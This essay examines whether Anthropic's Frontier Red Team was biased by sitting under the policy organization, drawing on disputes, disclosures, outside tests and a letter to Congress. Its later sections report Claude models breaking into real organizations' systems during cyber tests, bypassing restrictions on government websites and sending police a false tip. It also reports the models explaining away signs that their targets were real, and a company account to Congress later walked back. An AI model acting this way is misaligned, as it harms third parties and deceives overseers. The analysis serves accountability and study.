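Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made the first half of this accusation. Goldman reported that he accused Dario Amodei of regulatory capture. According to Huang, Amodei uses safety to scare lawmakers into passing rules that would help Anthropic at its rivals' expense, and wants to "control the entire industry". On a podcast, Amodei called this "an outrageous lie" and a "bad-faith distortion".

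Huang has interests of his own, since Anthropic supports limits on chip exports to China that cost Nvidia sales. The two companies were still at odds in July 2026, when Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign a Huang-led open letter to Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the same accusation against Jack Clark while Clark was head of policy. This concerned the red team more directly, because Clark was also its boss. In his written reply, Amodei said that Anthropic hadn't supported California's SB 53 until the bill exempted all but the biggest AI laboratories, 404 Media reported. He also wrote that Anthropic says so when it agrees with the government and proposes an alternative when it doesn't. The quarrel continued into August 2026, when Amodei, who rarely posts on X, published a long defense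 there of how Anthropic talks about risk, according to Fortune (2026).

The exemption is a good answer to the usual form of regulatory capture, in which large companies welcome rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, but export controls would still hold back Chinese laboratories that compete with Anthropic. In autumn 2026 thezvi covered a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block an AI company's systems. Thezvi thought the bill also had good provisions, but wasn't sure it was better than no law at all. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

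A company that drafts the law it will have to obey is open to Huang's accusation, whatever its motives. But the bill is evidence about Anthropic's policy work, and nothing suggests that it depended on a red-team result.

### Trust as a route to contracts

Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer and defense technology executive, told Goldman that safety work can win business. She had seen companies that make safety and transparency central to their strategy gain credibility with regulators and help shape the rules. In her view, this determines who gets "the highest-value, most mission-critical deployments". Goldman described the team's placement as reflecting its roles in finding risks, telling the public about them, and marketing. Jen Weedon thought the placement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington.

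Anthropic was certainly seeking the government's trust. In July 2025 it formed an advisory council on national security and the public sector, whose members included former senators, senior defense officials and nuclear experts. The Defense Department awarded Anthropic a large agreement the same month.

The strategy then went badly. The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, and opponents of the company later used its warnings about AI against it in court. By July, Axios was calling Anthropic the most isolated leader in AI, with strained relations with policymakers, developers and partners. Anderson could still be right, because the hope of contracts could have influenced the team's work in 2025 even if the contracts were later in danger.

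The team's choice of topics is better evidence. In 2025, when it was under Clark's policy organization and the government was a satisfied customer, only one of its ten known posts was mainly useful to officials. Others were about an office shop and a robot dog. The posts that best fit Anthropic's policy aims, on military targeting and the Chinese model GLM-5.3, appeared in September 2026, six months after the team had left. If policy staff had been choosing the topics, posts like these should have appeared earlier. But the count covers only published work, and the team also briefed officials in private.

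### Lin's test

Herb Lin's test is whether the policy team's security concerns will win out when they conflict with Anthropic's business. He told Goldman that the outcome would depend on who was in charge at the time, and wondered whether the same people would still be there in two years. Amodei, Clark and Logan Graham were all still at Anthropic a year later, so nobody has yet seen how new leaders would behave.

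The company has made some sacrifices since then. The largest may be its decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes others. In April the company stopped changing the environments it uses for reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The freeze lasted about a month, and the company found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. That spring it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. After the break-ins, it paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning.

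These pauses may also have been good business. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic and OpenAI, both reportedly preparing to sell shares, seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers. Anthropic's pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI was pausing some of its own training over the same summer. Stopping while a competitor kept going would be a harder test, and Anthropic weakened its commitment to do that in February 2026.

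Lin was also asking about concerns that come from the policy team, and most of these don't seem to have started there. Anthropic's security team led the spring effort on defenses, and the problems with training environments were a matter for the people who build and monitor them. Only the decision on Mythos Preview clearly depended on the red team's experiments. Anthropic had its first models of that class in February, moved the team out of policy on 11 March, and announced the restriction on 7 April, so it may have made the decision partly before the move and partly after. The decision shows that executives listened to the red team at about that time, but a red team in the research organization with the same results might have persuaded them just as easily.

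### What outside testers found

If the team exaggerated Claude's abilities to impress officials, outside testers should find less than it claimed. Mythos Preview is the best case to check because Anthropic had a lot to gain from saying the model was too capable for general release. That claim justified Project Glasswing and was also good advertising.

UK AISI's tests of the model in April 2026 included a simulated 32-step attack. Such an attack demands different abilities from most of the tests Anthropic emphasized. Finding one flaw in a browser is difficult, but an intruder in a network has to complete many tasks in a row and recover when one fails.

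The institute found Mythos Preview better than its predecessors. But the institute's simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive tools, so it couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A reader of Anthropic's most striking claims could easily have missed that this question was still open. The institute confirmed Anthropic's main claim, that the model could find and exploit flaws, but was more restrained about what followed from it.

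Outside findings have also supported the team's more politically convenient work. Before the red team published its warning about GLM-5.3, CAISI had ranked the model first among open-weight models for cyber ability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in warning about a Chinese competitor, but the warning was accurate about the model's rank.

In disputes with outsiders, Anthropic has usually taken the more reassuring position. In June 2026 it disputed the seriousness of Amazon's finding of a possible way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, according to a news report reproduced by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo. METR found in its May review that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research, though METR agreed with the conclusion. Neither dispute was directly about a Frontier Red Team result. Both are more consistent with Anthropic understating its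 own problems than with Huang's accusation.

Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and their selection is biased. METR reviews Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe, so it is more likely to catch false reassurance than false alarms. People who think the dangers are overblown, such as Yann LeCun, who called current models "dumber than a cat" when he was a chief scientist at Meta, have mostly argued from general principles rather than from tests of unreleased models.

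Agreement with outsiders also can't show whether the team chose its topics fairly. Goldman mentioned critics who wanted AI companies to focus on present-day harms, such as models that encourage self-harm or reinforce stereotypes. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team handles the first of these. This could be a sensible division of labor, or it could mean that the dangers of most interest to Washington went to the team with a special duty to publish. Comparison with UK AISI doesn't help settle this, because UK AISI is a government security body with much the same priorities.

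### Disclosures that hurt the company

On 30 July 2026, in a post under the Frontier Red Team's name, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during cyber tests. The tests used fictional targets, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, the models did have access, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise.

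Anthropic had started looking for intrusions after OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended its cyber tests on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test sessions, and notified the organizations on 27 July, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests*. Two of them hadn't known about the intrusions.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, and the first review had missed it. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including all of the red team's, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case of similar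 or worse severity. SC Media reported that in the January case the model had tried eight times to abandon its task before it did any harm, and that Anthropic was less concerned about this case than the others.

Less serious cases followed in October. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Claude had exploited basic software flaws, bypassed restrictions on public data and submitted forms it shouldn't have, sometimes on the websites of federal, state and local agencies. One model had sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact".

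These disclosures show that Anthropic doesn't suppress every embarrassing finding. They gave its critics in Congress material to use against it while it was preparing to sell shares. In its September assessment, Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release had failed to warn it of misalignment (behavior that departs from what its developers intended) this severe, even though it asks the public to trust its tests.

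But silence would have been risky too. Once Anthropic had told the affected organizations, any of them could have gone to the press. In October the Philadelphia police announced the false tip on the same day as Anthropic's report. OpenAI had also made its own announcement first, in July, and some security experts thought this had given Anthropic an opening to discuss its own mistakes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, had dismissed OpenAI's announcement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

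An AI company that admits its model broke into a real company is also claiming that the model is good at breaking in. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that AI companies trying to use such incidents for marketing or fundraising are "playing with fire", because prosecutors could bring charges. He gave no evidence that Anthropic had used them this way.

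The larger gap is what outsiders never hear about. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade Research, a group that studies AI's offensive abilities, told reporters he suspected that other top companies had undetected or undisclosed incidents. The same could be true of Anthropic. The fourth case remained hidden for about seven months and surfaced because the company was preparing evidence for an outsider.

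### The letter to Congress

Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins changed over six weeks. In July the company described them as closer to an operational failure, writing that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. The company was cautiously optimistic about one model that had stopped when it realized its target was real.

On 10 August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members of Congress in asking Anthropic to provide its logs and answer a list of questions. Anthropic replied on 24 August. Calvin later quoted a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". He didn't identify the letter, but it was most likely this reply.

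| Date in 2026 | Audience | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Public, under the Frontier Red Team's name | Closer to an operational failure, because Claude believed the real targets were part of the exercise |
| Probably 24 August | Congress | A consequence of the misconfiguration |
| 31 August | Public, in a company post | A failure of operational security, and two alignment problems |
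| 9 September | Public, under the Alignment label | Two forms of misalignment, and an admission that the July claims about Claude's beliefs were too strong |

The two alignment problems were biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to explain away signs that it was on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's researchers found the clearest evidence of biased reasoning by showing the same information to separate copies of the model. During reruns of the incident, Claude Mythos 5 treated only 1 percent of the results of its actions as signs of a real system. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown those results without the preceding task, judged 79 percent of them to be real, according to SC Media. The model could evidently recognize the real internet when it wasn't trying to solve the exercise.

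The researchers were also less optimistic than they had been in July. The model had stopped by itself in one incident, but it continued the attack in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. The researchers concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 had known its target was a real company and had assumed it was allowed to attack.

Part of the sentence to Congress was defensible. In September Anthropic still found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, so someone choosing words carefully could have sincerely denied "misaligned goals." But a member of Congress would probably have read the sentence to mean that the models had behaved properly in a badly built test, and Anthropic published the opposite a week later.

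Anthropic gave Congress some of the facts that undermined its explanation. In his response of 2 September, Casar (2026) quoted a passage in which the company said that Mythos 5 had correctly identified what would count as a real-world attack and had then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". He noted that the company's reply also described follow-up experiments on what the model believed, but gave few of their results. Anthropic was therefore still investigating whether the models had fooled themselves when it sent the reply, and it would have been safer to say that it didn't yet know.

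Casar called the reply insufficient. He said Anthropic hadn't released the logs, hadn't fully answered most of the questions, and hadn't said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized environment in the past year. He also asked whether the company could now affirm that there were only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic announced the fourth. It is unclear whether anyone at the company already knew about it on 24 August.

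Calvin wrote that Anthropic later walked back its claim to Congress. The posts of 31 August and 9 September did this in substance, although it is unclear whether the company sent Congress a corrected letter. In its September assessment, Anthropic said that wanting to disclose the incidents quickly had limited its early analysis, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Amodei told Calvin in October that the letter was one of the things Anthropic could have handled better.

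Haste is a reasonable excuse for the July disclosure, which came a week after the review began, but a weaker one for a letter sent almost four weeks later. The mistake also favored the company, which fits the second half of the accusation. But ordinary caution about legal liability could have led to the same sentence, and it is not known who wrote it. Sarah Heck's Public Policy team deals with Congress, so it probably had some part in the reply.

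If so, the separation of March 2026 may have helped, because the people who had to answer Congress were no longer in charge of researchers studying the same events. But the July disclosure, which carried the red team's label months after the team had left the policy organization, contained the same reassuring explanation as the letter. The harsher account carried the label of Alignment, a group that was under technical leadership when Goldman described the company in 2025. This is the best evidence that a team's place in the company affects its wording, but it is thin, because the Alignment researchers had six weeks and better methods, and a label doesn't show who wrote or approved the text.

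### Possible comparisons

A good test of the placement would need two companies alike in everything except where the red team reported. The nearest available comparison is OpenAI, whose red team sat closer to research and security in 2025. Its record on disclosure in the summer of 2026 was also mixed. It published a full technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, but it hadn't disclosed another incident, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki, until Reuters reported it, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

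Casar's letters allow a closer comparison, because he asked both companies for information at the same time. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) reports that he called both replies insufficient and complained that neither company had released its logs. His complaints were much the same even though the companies place their red teams differently. The companies' lawyers and planned share sales are a likelier cause of the replies' shortcomings than where their red teams are placed. But Casar was judging what executives told Congress, and a red team may have little influence on that at any company.

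The team's publications can be compared before and after Anthropic moved it in March 2026, but the models improved so much that spring that their progress could also explain any change. The people hardly changed either. Clark was above the team before and after the move, and he could have wanted the same things from it as head of the institute as he did as head of policy.

Anthropic researchers outside the policy organization have also attached political recommendations to technical findings, as the red team did in its posts on targeting and GLM-5.3, so the practice doesn't depend on reporting to a policy executive. The Alignment assessment in September included an argument for a coordinated, verifiable way to pace AI development across the industry. By then, more than 1,100 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a letter asking the US government for help with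 such a mechanism, Fortune reported.

None of these comparisons covers the choice of which experiments to run, where bias would be hardest to see. METR's agreement with Anthropic lets employees share confidential information about the break-ins, which is more access than outsiders usually get. To judge whether the placement biases the findings, an outsider would need similar access to the tests the red team proposed before March 2026, including the ones it dropped, and to the people who decided which to run.
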